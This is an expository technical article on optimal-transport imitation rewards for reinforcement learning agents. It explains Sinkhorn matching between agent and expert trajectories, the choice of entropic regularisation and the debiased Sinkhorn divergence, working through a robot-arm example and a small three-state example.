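# Optimal transport as an imitation reward: scoring an agent by the Wasserstein distance between its trajectory and an expert's

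## Imitation without a reward function

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, from recordings of an expert doing the task. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, like shovelling a pile of sand into a new shape with the least work. Since 2019, researchers have combined the two. They find the lowest-cost match between an agent's attempt and the expert's recording, then penalise the agent at each step by that step's share of the total cost. The penalty replaces a reward function that somebody would otherwise have to write by hand. For suitable cost functions, the lowest total cost is the Wasserstein distance between the attempt and the recording.

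### States, actions and a missing reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent finds itself in a state and takes an action; the environment then moves it to a new state and hands back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state or gives a probability to each possible action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states in it, with or without the actions, is a trajectory. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

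$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

All of this assumes a reward. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) use the example of a robot arm that must pick up a block from a table and put it down at a target. The state holds the position, rotation and velocity of the arm and the block. An action is a small displacement of the hand plus a command to open or close the gripper. A reward could track the block's progress towards the target, but somebody would have to measure that progress in every trial, and the reward would give no credit for a good grasp before the block moved. Some skills are hard to describe at all, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup, an example from another survey, *Physical AI* (2026).

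People can often demonstrate a behaviour that is hard to specify. A demonstration is an expert's trajectory for the learner to imitate. Here, the learner has only one or a few demonstrations, and they may not include the expert's actions. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dancer, who can perform a routine in front of a camera but cannot report the muscle activations behind it.

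### Copying the actions, or guessing the reward

If the demonstration includes actions, the most direct way to use it is behaviour cloning, which fits the policy by supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as the input and the expert's action as the target. The arm needs no trial and error. But when the policy runs, a small error can produce a scene that no demonstration contains. For example, the gripper might close a few millimetres off and tilt the block. The policy's next action is then unreliable and may move the arm even further from the demonstrated states.

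Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how severe this compounding can be. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over $T$ steps the extra loss can reach $T^2\varepsilon$, because the chance of a slip somewhere grows like $T\varepsilon$ and one slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is 10, against 0.1 if each slip spoiled only its own step. The bound is tight, since some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains. Where the expert can recover quickly from a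 slip, the extra loss then grows only in proportion to $T$, but the expert must be available throughout training.

Later theory is more pessimistic about behaviour cloning for robots. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, even in control systems that look benign, whereas with discrete actions it grows at most polynomially. The same paper shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert data are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two practical remedies: committing to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory demonstrations. Behaviour cloning therefore remains viable, but it still needs the expert's actions, and a single clean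 demonstration provides very little spread.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores best, then trains a policy on that reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) notes that compounding error is not an issue for this approach, because the reward ranks whole trajectories, but that many of these algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem inside every step of the search. *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) points out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so extra constraints are needed to select one reward function.

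### Imitation as matching where a policy goes

Ho and Ermon got rid of the inner loop by working out what policy the two stages produce in the end. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots\,\bigr]$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the chance that an agent following the policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. The bracket adds up these chances over time, discounting later times. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. If the arm hovers above the block for a long time, the hovering states get a large share.

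The expected return of a policy is its average reward under $\rho_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function of states and actions, including the unknown true one. This makes matching the expert's occupancy measure a sensible substitute for knowing the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the reward function, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's.

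A few demonstrations provide only a sample of that measure. Matching the sample exactly would rule out every state missing from it, so a practical method has to tolerate small differences and penalise large ones. This requires a way to quantify how far apart two distributions are, and the choice matters a good deal.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method Ho and Ermon built on this analysis, gets its reward from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. In the loop described in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), the agent acts, the discriminator trains on the new data, and the policy then trains on a reward such as $-\ln(1 - D(s,a))$. This reward rises with $D$, the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the expert. With an ideal discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen-Shannon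 divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on a simulated humanoid, and it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent of expert performance on the same task, though it needed less data than the adversarial method on a simpler reaching task. The adversarial method also needed roughly as much trial and error as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

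### When agent and expert do not overlap

Early in training, the arm waves in mid-air and visits almost no state that appears in the demonstration, so a discriminator can easily tell the two apart. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that if two distributions occupy separate, closed and bounded regions, some discriminator separates them with perfect accuracy and has zero gradient on both. They tested this on image generators by freezing a generator and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the images were already good.

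For a reinforcement learner, a flat discriminator means a constant reward. If $D$ is 0 on everything the agent does, then $-\ln(1-D)$ is also 0, so no action gets a higher reward than another and the expected update to the policy is zero. Diwan and colleagues applied the theorem to imitation in this way and ran experiments on adversarial motion priors, a widely used method for physically simulated characters. In one experiment, they froze the policy for a walking task, kept training the discriminator, and found that the rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely.

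This problem should not be overstated, because real discriminators are imperfect, and engineers deliberately keep them so, for instance by penalising steep changes in their output. In their own comparison, Diwan and colleagues found that adversarial motion priors ended with a lower pose error than their non-adversarial alternative on four of six single skills. But the problem persists. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on legged robots, starts from the observation that discriminators saturate early and leave the policy with uninformative rewards. It traces part of the problem to the demonstrations. Human motion mapped onto a robot's body can include feet that slide or sink into the floor, and a discriminator can pick out these artefacts instead of the behaviour that matters.

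The smallest possible example shows what a distance changes. Let the expert spend all its time at a point $x$ and the agent all its time at another point $y$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, probably the most common measure of difference between distributions, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

At $z = x$ the expert's probability $p$ is 1 and the agent's probability $q$ is 0, so the ratio is infinite, and so is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, however close the points are. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also the same at any distance above zero, $\log 2$. The Wasserstein distance is $d(x,y)$, the distance between the points, because the only way to match the distributions is to move all the weight from one point to the other. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives an example with points at 0 and 10 on a line, where the Wasserstein distance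 is 10. If the agent moves from 10 to 3, the Wasserstein distance falls to 3, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays infinite until the agent is exactly at 0.

This also holds for distributions that are not single points. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of two parallel line segments a distance $|\theta|$ apart, with weight spread evenly along each. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other. The other divergences stay at their maximum until the segments coincide, then drop to zero. Trajectories are more like these segments than like overlapping clouds, because a few hundred states in a space with dozens of coordinates will rarely coincide exactly with a few hundred others.

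The argument from image generation has to be adapted for robots. An image generator learns from the gradient of the distance, which training can propagate back through the network. A robot's environment provides no such gradient, but states nearer to the expert's can still earn more reward than states further away, so a clumsy attempt that comes slightly closer scores higher. This makes the reward depend heavily on $d$, the cost function that measures how different two states are. If $d$ is small for two camera images because the table looks the same in both, an arm that ignores the block will score nearly as well as the expert. Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of $d$ as the main modelling decision in the approach. A better $d$ does not help if the robot is physically unable to follow the demonstration.

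### The method on a robot arm

Suppose a person guides a robot arm through one successful pick-up, recorded as 80 camera images. The untrained arm then makes its own attempt, recorded as 100 images.

First, an encoder network turns each of the 180 images into a vector. Ideally, images of similar situations get similar vectors. The cost function then compares every vector from the attempt with every vector from the demonstration, producing a cost matrix with 100 rows and 80 columns.

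The next step is to match the arm's states to the expert's. Each arm state has a weight of 1/100, and each expert state has a weight of 1/80. A transport plan specifies how much of each arm state's weight goes to each expert state. Each arm state must give away exactly its own weight, and each expert state must receive exactly its own. The best plan has the smallest total distance, with each distance multiplied by the weight moved across it, and the Sinkhorn algorithm quickly finds a close approximation.

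The rule about weights prevents an arm from scoring well by copying only one part of the demonstration. Suppose the expert hovered above the block in 20 of its 80 images, and the arm hovered in all 100 of its own. The expert's hovering states can take only a quarter of the arm's weight. The other three quarters must go to states in which the expert approaches, lifts or carries the block, and those matches add large distances to the total. The attempt scores badly as a whole, even though every image in it closely resembles one in the demonstration.

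The reward for each step is then minus the cost of matching that state to the expert's states, weighted by the plan. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm takes these 100 rewards and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. If the fingers close on the block and raise it in a later attempt, the lifting states match states in the demonstration at low cost, and the policy shifts towards the actions that produced them. The computation starts over with a new cost matrix for each attempt and never uses the expert's actions.

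*Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023) uses this method, with the cosine distance between encoded images as the cost. Its stated reason for using optimal transport is that an adversarial reward keeps changing as the discriminator trains. A transport reward is steadier but not fixed, because a state's match depends on the rest of its trajectory. Papagiannis and Li had already raised this difficulty.

### From 2019 to 2022

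This line of work begins with *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019), which kept the adversarial set-up but trained a dual potential, a function giving the marginal change in total cost from adding weight at a state, and used it as the reward. They reported learning from one demonstration. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, by Dadashi and colleagues, dropped the adversarial training and matched each state greedily as the episode unfolded, which gives an upper bound on the true distance. Papagiannis and Li (preprint 2020, published 2022) computed the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm and took the reward directly from it, though they again used adversarial training to learn the cost function. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) used the same kind of matching to assign rewards to trajectories already recorded from other policies.

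## Matching two trajectories with the Sinkhorn algorithm

This method computes every reward from a match between two trajectories, so the match must be precisely defined and fast to compute.

### The transport problem

The agent's trajectory consists of the states $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and the expert's consists of the states $y_1,\dots,y_{T_E}$. Each agent state has weight $1/T$ and each expert state has weight $1/T_E$, so each trajectory's weights sum to one. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) choose equal weights in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* because they regard every time step as equally important.

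The cost matrix has the entries $C_{ij} = c(x_i, y_j)$, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that the transport plan sends from agent state $i$ to expert state $j$. In symbols, the transport problem is

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{T} \ \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_E} \ \text{for every } j$$

The two sets of equations are the marginal constraints. The plan that spreads the weight evenly, with $P_{ij} = 1/(T\,T_E)$, always satisfies them. A state may split its weight among several partners, and some states must when the trajectories differ in length. For example, the robot arm's 100 images cannot be matched one-to-one with the expert's 80.

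This is a linear program, because the total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of $P$. For the robot arm it has 8,000 unknowns and 180 equations, one of which follows from the others. Because the program is linear, at least one optimal plan is at a corner of the set of valid plans, and a corner has at most $T + T_E - 1$ non-zero entries, which is 179 here. At least 7,821 entries of such a plan are zero, so it is close to a hard assignment.

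Standard solvers such as the network simplex method find an exact optimum, but slowly. According to *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013), their running time grows at least as fast as $n^3 \log n$ for $n$ points on each side, so doubling the length of both trajectories multiplies the work by more than eight. At the time, one comparison of distributions with a few hundred points could take several seconds. An imitation learner needs a new comparison after every episode, and a training run may have thousands. Exact solvers have improved since. Zhu and colleagues describe HiRef, a 2025 method whose running time grows only slightly faster than $n$, but it needs datasets of equal size and a cost matrix with a simple low-rank structure. It is also exact only if its subproblems are solved perfectly, which real solvers cannot guarantee.

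### When the total is a Wasserstein distance

The minimum total cost yields a Wasserstein distance only if the cost is $d(x,y)^p$ for some metric $d$ and some power $p \ge 1$. The Wasserstein distance is then the $p$-th root of the minimum. A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For example, if the cost is squared Euclidean distance, the minimum is the square of a Wasserstein distance.

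The cosine cost, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is not a metric, because it is zero between a vector and the same vector doubled in length. It also breaks the triangle inequality: two vectors at right angles have a cost of 1, but the costs to and from the vector halfway between them sum to only $0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586$. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the result a transport cost and reserve the name Wasserstein for costs that are a metric raised to a power. For vectors of length one, though, the cosine cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the minimum total cost is half a squared Wasserstein distance between the rescaled vectors. The matching works for any finite cost matrix, but if the cost can be zero between different states, a total of zero doesn't guarantee that the agent visited the expert's states in the expert's proportions.

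### A stalled agent

A small example can be solved by hand. The expert moves along a line through positions 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts at 0, moves to 1 and stalls there, so its states are 0, 1 and 1. Every state has weight 1/3, and the cost is the distance $|x-y|$. With the agent's states as rows and the expert's as columns,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

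Matching the states in order gives a total of $(0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3$. To prove that no plan does better, attach a number $f_i$ to each agent state and a number $g_j$ to each expert state, such that $f_i + g_j \le C_{ij}$ for every pair. Because of the marginal constraints, any valid plan then satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \;\ge\; \sum_{i,j} (f_i + g_j)P_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_i f_i + \frac{1}{T_E}\sum_j g_j$$

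Any such numbers therefore give a lower bound on the cost. The best lower bound equals the minimum, and the numbers that achieve it are the dual potentials. Here $f = (0, -1, -1)$ and $g = (0, 1, 2)$ satisfy every inequality and give $(-2 + 3)/3 = 1/3$, so 1/3 is the minimum.

The potentials also reveal which matches an optimal plan can contain. As *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows, it can put weight only where $f_i + g_j$ equals $C_{ij}$. In the example, equality fails only between the stalled states and expert state 0, where $-1$ is less than 1. Expert state 0 must therefore get all its weight from agent state 0, and the two stalled states share expert states 1 and 2 between them:

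$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & t & 1/3 - t \\ 0 & 1/3 - t & t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1/3$$

Every plan in this family has a transport cost of 1/3. A simplex solver returns one of the two corners, $t = 0$ or $t = 1/3$, depending on its implementation. That plan matches one stalled state to expert state 1 at zero cost and the other, identical stalled state to expert state 2.

### Adding entropy

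Cuturi's remedy for the slow computation also removes this arbitrariness. It adds a term that favours plans whose weight is spread out. The entropy of a plan is

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(\log P_{ij} - 1)$$

and the regularised problem, under the same marginal constraints, is

$$\min_{P} \ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

The idea of adding an entropy term came from traffic planning. According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the optimal plan tends to use only a few routes, but real traffic is more diffuse, so by 1969 planners had added the term to their models to get more realistic predictions.

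The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex, so there is exactly one best plan. All its entries are positive, because the slope of $p \log p$ is infinitely steep at zero and moving a little weight into an empty entry always pays. This means that the derivation can ignore the condition $P \ge 0$ and deal only with the marginal constraints. With one multiplier for each constraint, again written $f_i$ and $g_j$, the Lagrangian is

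$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P) - \sum_i f_i\Bigl(\sum_j P_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{T}\Bigr) - \sum_j g_j\Bigl(\sum_i P_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{T_E}\Bigr)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $P_{ij}$ to zero gives $C_{ij} + \varepsilon \log P_{ij} - f_i - g_j = 0$, and therefore

$$P_{ij} = e^{f_i/\varepsilon}\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, e^{g_j/\varepsilon} = u_i K_{ij} v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

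In matrix form, $P = \mathrm{diag}(u)\,K\,\mathrm{diag}(v)$. The matrix $K$ is known from the start and has large entries where states are similar. The only unknowns are the scaling factors in $u$ and $v$, one for each row and one for each column, which reduces the robot arm's 8,000 unknowns to 180.

### The row and column updates

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors by correcting the rows and the columns in turn:

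1. Compute $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Rescale the rows: $u_i = \dfrac{1/T}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j}$. Each row of the plan now has the right sum, but the columns may not.
3. Rescale the columns: $v_j = \dfrac{1/T_E}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}$. Each column now has the right sum, but the rows may be slightly off.
4. Add up the absolute errors of the row sums. If the total is above a chosen tolerance, and the number of iterations is below a chosen limit, go back to step 2.
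5. Return $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$.

The procedure is much older than its use in machine learning. *Computational Optimal Transport* traces the iterations to 1912 and credits Richard Sinkhorn with proving convergence in 1964.

For the stalled agent with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the entries of $K$ are $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.135 & 0.018 \\ 0.135 & 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1 & 0.135 \end{pmatrix}$$

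The rows add up to 1.154, 1.271 and 1.271. Dividing 1/3 by these sums gives $u = (0.289, 0.262, 0.262)$ and the plan

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.289 & 0.039 & 0.005 \\ 0.036 & 0.262 & 0.036 \\ 0.036 & 0.262 & 0.036 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its columns add up to 0.360, 0.564 and 0.076. Expert state 2, which the agent never reached, receives less than a quarter of its share, and expert state 1 receives far too much. The column update corrects both, with $v = (0.926, 0.591, 4.369)$:

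$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.268 & 0.023 & 0.023 \\ 0.033 & 0.155 & 0.155 \\ 0.033 & 0.155 & 0.155 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows now add up to 0.314, 0.343 and 0.343 instead of 0.333, a total error of 0.039. The second iteration brings the error down to 0.022 and the third to 0.012. After eight iterations it is below 0.001, and the plan settles at

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.278 & 0.028 & 0.028 \\ 0.028 & 0.153 & 0.153 \\ 0.028 & 0.153 & 0.153 \end{pmatrix}$$

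The transport cost, the sum of $C_{ij}P_{ij}$ without the entropy term, is 0.445. It cannot be below the exact minimum of 1/3, because the regularised plan satisfies the same constraints as the exact plan. The two stalled states now have identical rows in $P$. The plan does not depend on when each state occurred, but forbidding matches between distant time steps is one way to account for timing.

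### How many iterations

Each iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector twice. For the robot arm, that takes 16,000 multiplications of individual numbers, which a graphics processor does very quickly. Cuturi timed the algorithm against two exact solvers on random problems, stopping it once an iteration changed the scaling factors by less than 0.01. For large problems, the Sinkhorn algorithm was more than 100,000 times faster on the same processor. Its answers were only approximate, but most applications don't need exact ones.

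The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. *Computational Optimal Transport* reproduces a bound by Franklin and Lorenz on this factor in terms of the entries of $K$. In the example, the bound is 0.58 and the actual factor is 0.56. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ slow convergence. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the actual factor is 0.97, so each iteration removes only 3 per cent of the remaining error.

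*Stabilized Sparse Scaling Algorithms for Entropy Regularized Transport Problems* (2016) lists several ways to decide when to stop iterating: a tolerance on the marginal error, a tolerance on the gap between the plan's cost and the lower bound computed from the potentials, or a fixed number of iterations. Cuturi recommended a fixed number because checking for convergence slows down parallel hardware, and he used 20 iterations in an experiment on classifying handwritten digits.

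Stopping early can leave the rewards inaccurate even when the total transport cost has almost stopped changing. In the example, the total after one iteration is 0.4453, close to the final 0.4448, but the first row contributes 0.069 to it, compared with 0.084 in the final plan. This matters more for imitation than for classification, because a classifier needs only the total, while an imitation learner takes a separate reward from each row.

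An unfinished plan also violates the marginal constraints slightly. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) corrected this in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* by adding a rounding step, which scales down the rows and columns with too much weight and distributes the missing weight among those with too little. They proved that, with this step, the algorithm can get within any chosen error $\tau$ of the exact minimum in a time nearly proportional to the size of the cost matrix. Their bound grows like $1/\tau^3$, and later analyses improved this to $1/\tau^2$, so halving the error takes up to four times as long. These guarantees require $\varepsilon$ to shrink along with $\tau$. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, more iterations lead to the regularised plan, not the exact one.

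### Working with logarithms

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the entries of $K$ can become too small for the computer to store. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ in the example, the third column of $K$ is $e^{-400}$, $e^{-200}$ and $e^{-200}$, which all round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The column update then divides by their weighted sum, which is zero, and the algorithm fails. This is most likely when the expert visits a state far from every state the agent visited, which is normal early in training.

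The solution is to store $f_i = \varepsilon \log u_i$ and $g_j = \varepsilon \log v_j$ instead of the scaling factors. The row update becomes

$$f_i = \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{T} - \varepsilon \log \sum_j e^{(g_j - C_{ij})/\varepsilon}$$

and the column update has the same form with the roles of rows and columns exchanged. The sum can still underflow, so the program first finds the smallest value $m_i$ of $C_{ij} - g_j$ in the row and uses the identity

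$$-\varepsilon \log \sum_j e^{-(C_{ij} - g_j)/\varepsilon} = m_i - \varepsilon \log \sum_j e^{-(C_{ij} - g_j - m_i)/\varepsilon}$$

The largest term on the right is now $e^0 = 1$, so the sum cannot vanish. The result is a soft minimum, which approaches the ordinary minimum as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

This version gives the same plan and is stable for any positive $\varepsilon$, but it is much slower than multiplying by a stored matrix because it computes a new exponential for every entry in every update. *Stabilized Sparse Scaling Algorithms for Entropy Regularized Transport Problems* combines the two approaches, keeping the stability of logarithms and most of the speed of plain scaling.

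### Choosing epsilon

In the three-state example the regularised plan has a simple formula. By symmetry, the same weight $b$ goes from agent state 0 to each of expert states 1 and 2, and from each stalled state to expert state 0. The marginal constraints fix everything else, the transport cost is $1/3 + 4b$, and $b$ is the positive solution of

$$\bigl(e^{2/\varepsilon} - 1\bigr)\,b^2 + \frac{b}{2} - \frac{1}{18} = 0$$

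| $\varepsilon$ | Weight from agent state 0 to expert state 0 | Misplaced weight $b$ | Weight from a stalled state to each of expert states 1 and 2 | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.002 | 0.166 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.062 | 0.136 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.738 |
| towards infinity | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.778 |

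As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the plan approaches an exact optimum. If there are several, it approaches the one with the highest entropy. In the example this is $t = 1/6$, where each stalled state sends 1/6 to expert state 1 and 1/6 to expert state 2. *Entropic regularization of Monge's problem* (2026) notes that this result is well established for distributions on finitely many points, which covers trajectories; the difficult cases are continuous. *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* (2017) cites a proof that the error shrinks exponentially, and in the example $b$ is close to $0.236\,e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$.

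At the other extreme, the cost matrix no longer affects how states are matched. Every agent state sends the same weight to every expert state, so its share of the cost depends only on its average distance from the whole demonstration. A state that perfectly copies one moment of the demonstration gets no credit for doing so.

Only the ratio $C/\varepsilon$ appears in $K$, so the effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the costs. If an encoder changes during training and all its distances double, the plan changes as if $\varepsilon$ had been halved. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical costs. In Cuturi's digit experiment, cross-validation chose $\varepsilon$ from values between one fifth and one eleventh of the median cost, usually one ninth.

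These two pieces of advice give very different results. In the example, the median cost is 1. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the median raises the transport cost 74 per cent above the minimum, while setting it to one ninth of the median raises the cost by about 0.0001. The same fraction can blur the plan more on real data, where many points have close neighbours and spreading weight among them adds little to the transport cost. On the digits, Cuturi's regularised distances stayed about 10 per cent above the exact ones even for small $\varepsilon$. They still classified digits better than the exact distances did, so some blur can be useful, but results on digits are weak evidence about which value suits a robot. It is sensible to start with a small fraction of the median cost and then check whether the plan still distinguishes good matches from bad ones.

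### The cost of matching a distribution to itself

Without regularisation, the transport cost between a trajectory and a copy of itself is zero, because all of each state's weight can go to its own copy. The regularised plan always sends some weight to other states, because all its entries are positive. If the agent in the example copies the expert perfectly and visits 0, 1 and 2, the transport cost at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 0.170.

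Unlike a constant offset, this one depends on the trajectory, so it can rank a bad trajectory above a perfect one. Suppose an agent sits at position 1 for all three steps. Its states are identical, so every valid plan has the same transport cost, $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.667$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the perfect copy has a transport cost of 0.720, so the agent that never moves scores better. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes the general effect, in which the distribution with the lowest regularised cost collapses onto the point with the lowest average cost to the target as $\varepsilon$ grows. For a robot, this would mean staying somewhere in the middle of the demonstration.

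The usual correction subtracts the cost of matching each side to itself. Write $\alpha$ for the agent's distribution of states and $\beta$ for the expert's, and define the regularised cost as

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta) = \min_P \ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1/(T\,T_E)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the plan and the evenly spread plan. For fixed weights it differs from $-H(P)$ only by a constant, so the best plan is the same as before. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence is then

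$$S_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\beta,\beta)$$

The Sinkhorn divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. For the stalled agent at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the three regularised costs are 0.592, 0.259 and 0.462, and the divergence is 0.232. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the divergence tends to the exact cost of 1/3. Although it is not a metric, it is never negative if the function $e^{-c(x,y)/\varepsilon}$ is positive semidefinite, which holds for Euclidean, squared Euclidean and cosine costs.

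At $\varepsilon = 3$, the uncorrected cost was lower for the agent that never moved than for the perfect copy, but the divergence is 0.264 for that agent and 0 for the copy. The expert's self-cost is the same for every attempt, so the program can compute it once, and it does not affect the ranking. Subtracting the agent's self-cost does affect the ranking, because it favours trajectories that spread out, which counteracts the pull towards the middle. However, it requires solving a second matching problem for every episode. Zhu and colleagues report that the uncorrected version remains widely used in reinforcement learning. A small $\varepsilon$ is therefore the main protection against this bias in many existing methods.

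## From the match to a reward for each step

A transport plan gives an attempt one total cost, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward at every step. The standard rule charges each agent state for its own row of the plan:

$$r_i = -\sum_{j} C_{ij}P_{ij}$$

Row $i$ lists how much of agent state $i$'s weight goes to each expert state, so this transport reward is minus the cost of moving that weight. It is never positive, and it is zero only if all the weight goes to expert states at zero cost. Adding up the rewards gives minus the transport cost of the whole attempt:

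$$\sum_i r_i = -\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}$$

An agent that maximises the sum of its rewards therefore minimises the transport cost, which is how Chang and colleagues justify the rule. The equality holds only for an undiscounted sum. An agent that discounts future rewards has more reason to copy the beginning of the demonstration than the end.

### The stalled agent's rewards

In the three-state example, the expert passes through positions 0, 1 and 2, while the agent reaches position 1 and stalls. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the agent's three rewards approach $(0, -1/6, -1/6)$. Its first state is matched to the expert's first state, at distance zero, and each stalled state has a weight of 1/6 matched to the expert's state at position 2, one unit away. The rewards sum to $-1/3$, which is minus the transport cost.

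At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the rewards are about $(-0.084, -0.181, -0.181)$. The first state now has a penalty even though it copies the expert exactly, because the blurred plan sends about a sixth of its weight to expert states 1 and 2. A perfect copy of the demonstration also has small penalties at this setting, about $(-0.048, -0.074, -0.048)$. An exact solver gives rewards of either $(0, 0, -1/3)$ or $(0, -1/3, 0)$, which puts the whole penalty on one of two identical states.

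The nearest-state reward, which is minus the distance to the closest expert state, needs no transport plan. The stalled agent gets a reward of 0 at every step, the same as a perfect copy, because the expert also visited positions 0 and 1. Optimal transport penalises the stall only because its marginal constraint requires expert state 2 to receive a third of the weight, and the closest weight available is at position 1. Even so, *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) found that the nearest-state reward is often enough for learning from recorded data.

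### Later steps change earlier rewards

The best plan depends on every state in the attempt, so the rewards are available only when the episode ends. The learner has to store the episode, solve the matching problem and fill in the rewards before training on them. This is a minor inconvenience for a robot arm with 100-step episodes, but an obstacle for an agent that has to learn while it acts or whose episodes are very long.

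More seriously, the same state and action can earn different rewards in different episodes. Suppose two agents both start at position 0 and step right to position 1. The first carries on to position 2 and copies the expert perfectly, so its reward for reaching position 1 is 0. The second stalls, and its reward for the same step is $-1/6$. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, illustrate the effect with two agents that share their first two transitions and then diverge, and warn that this inconsistency could make value learning less stable.

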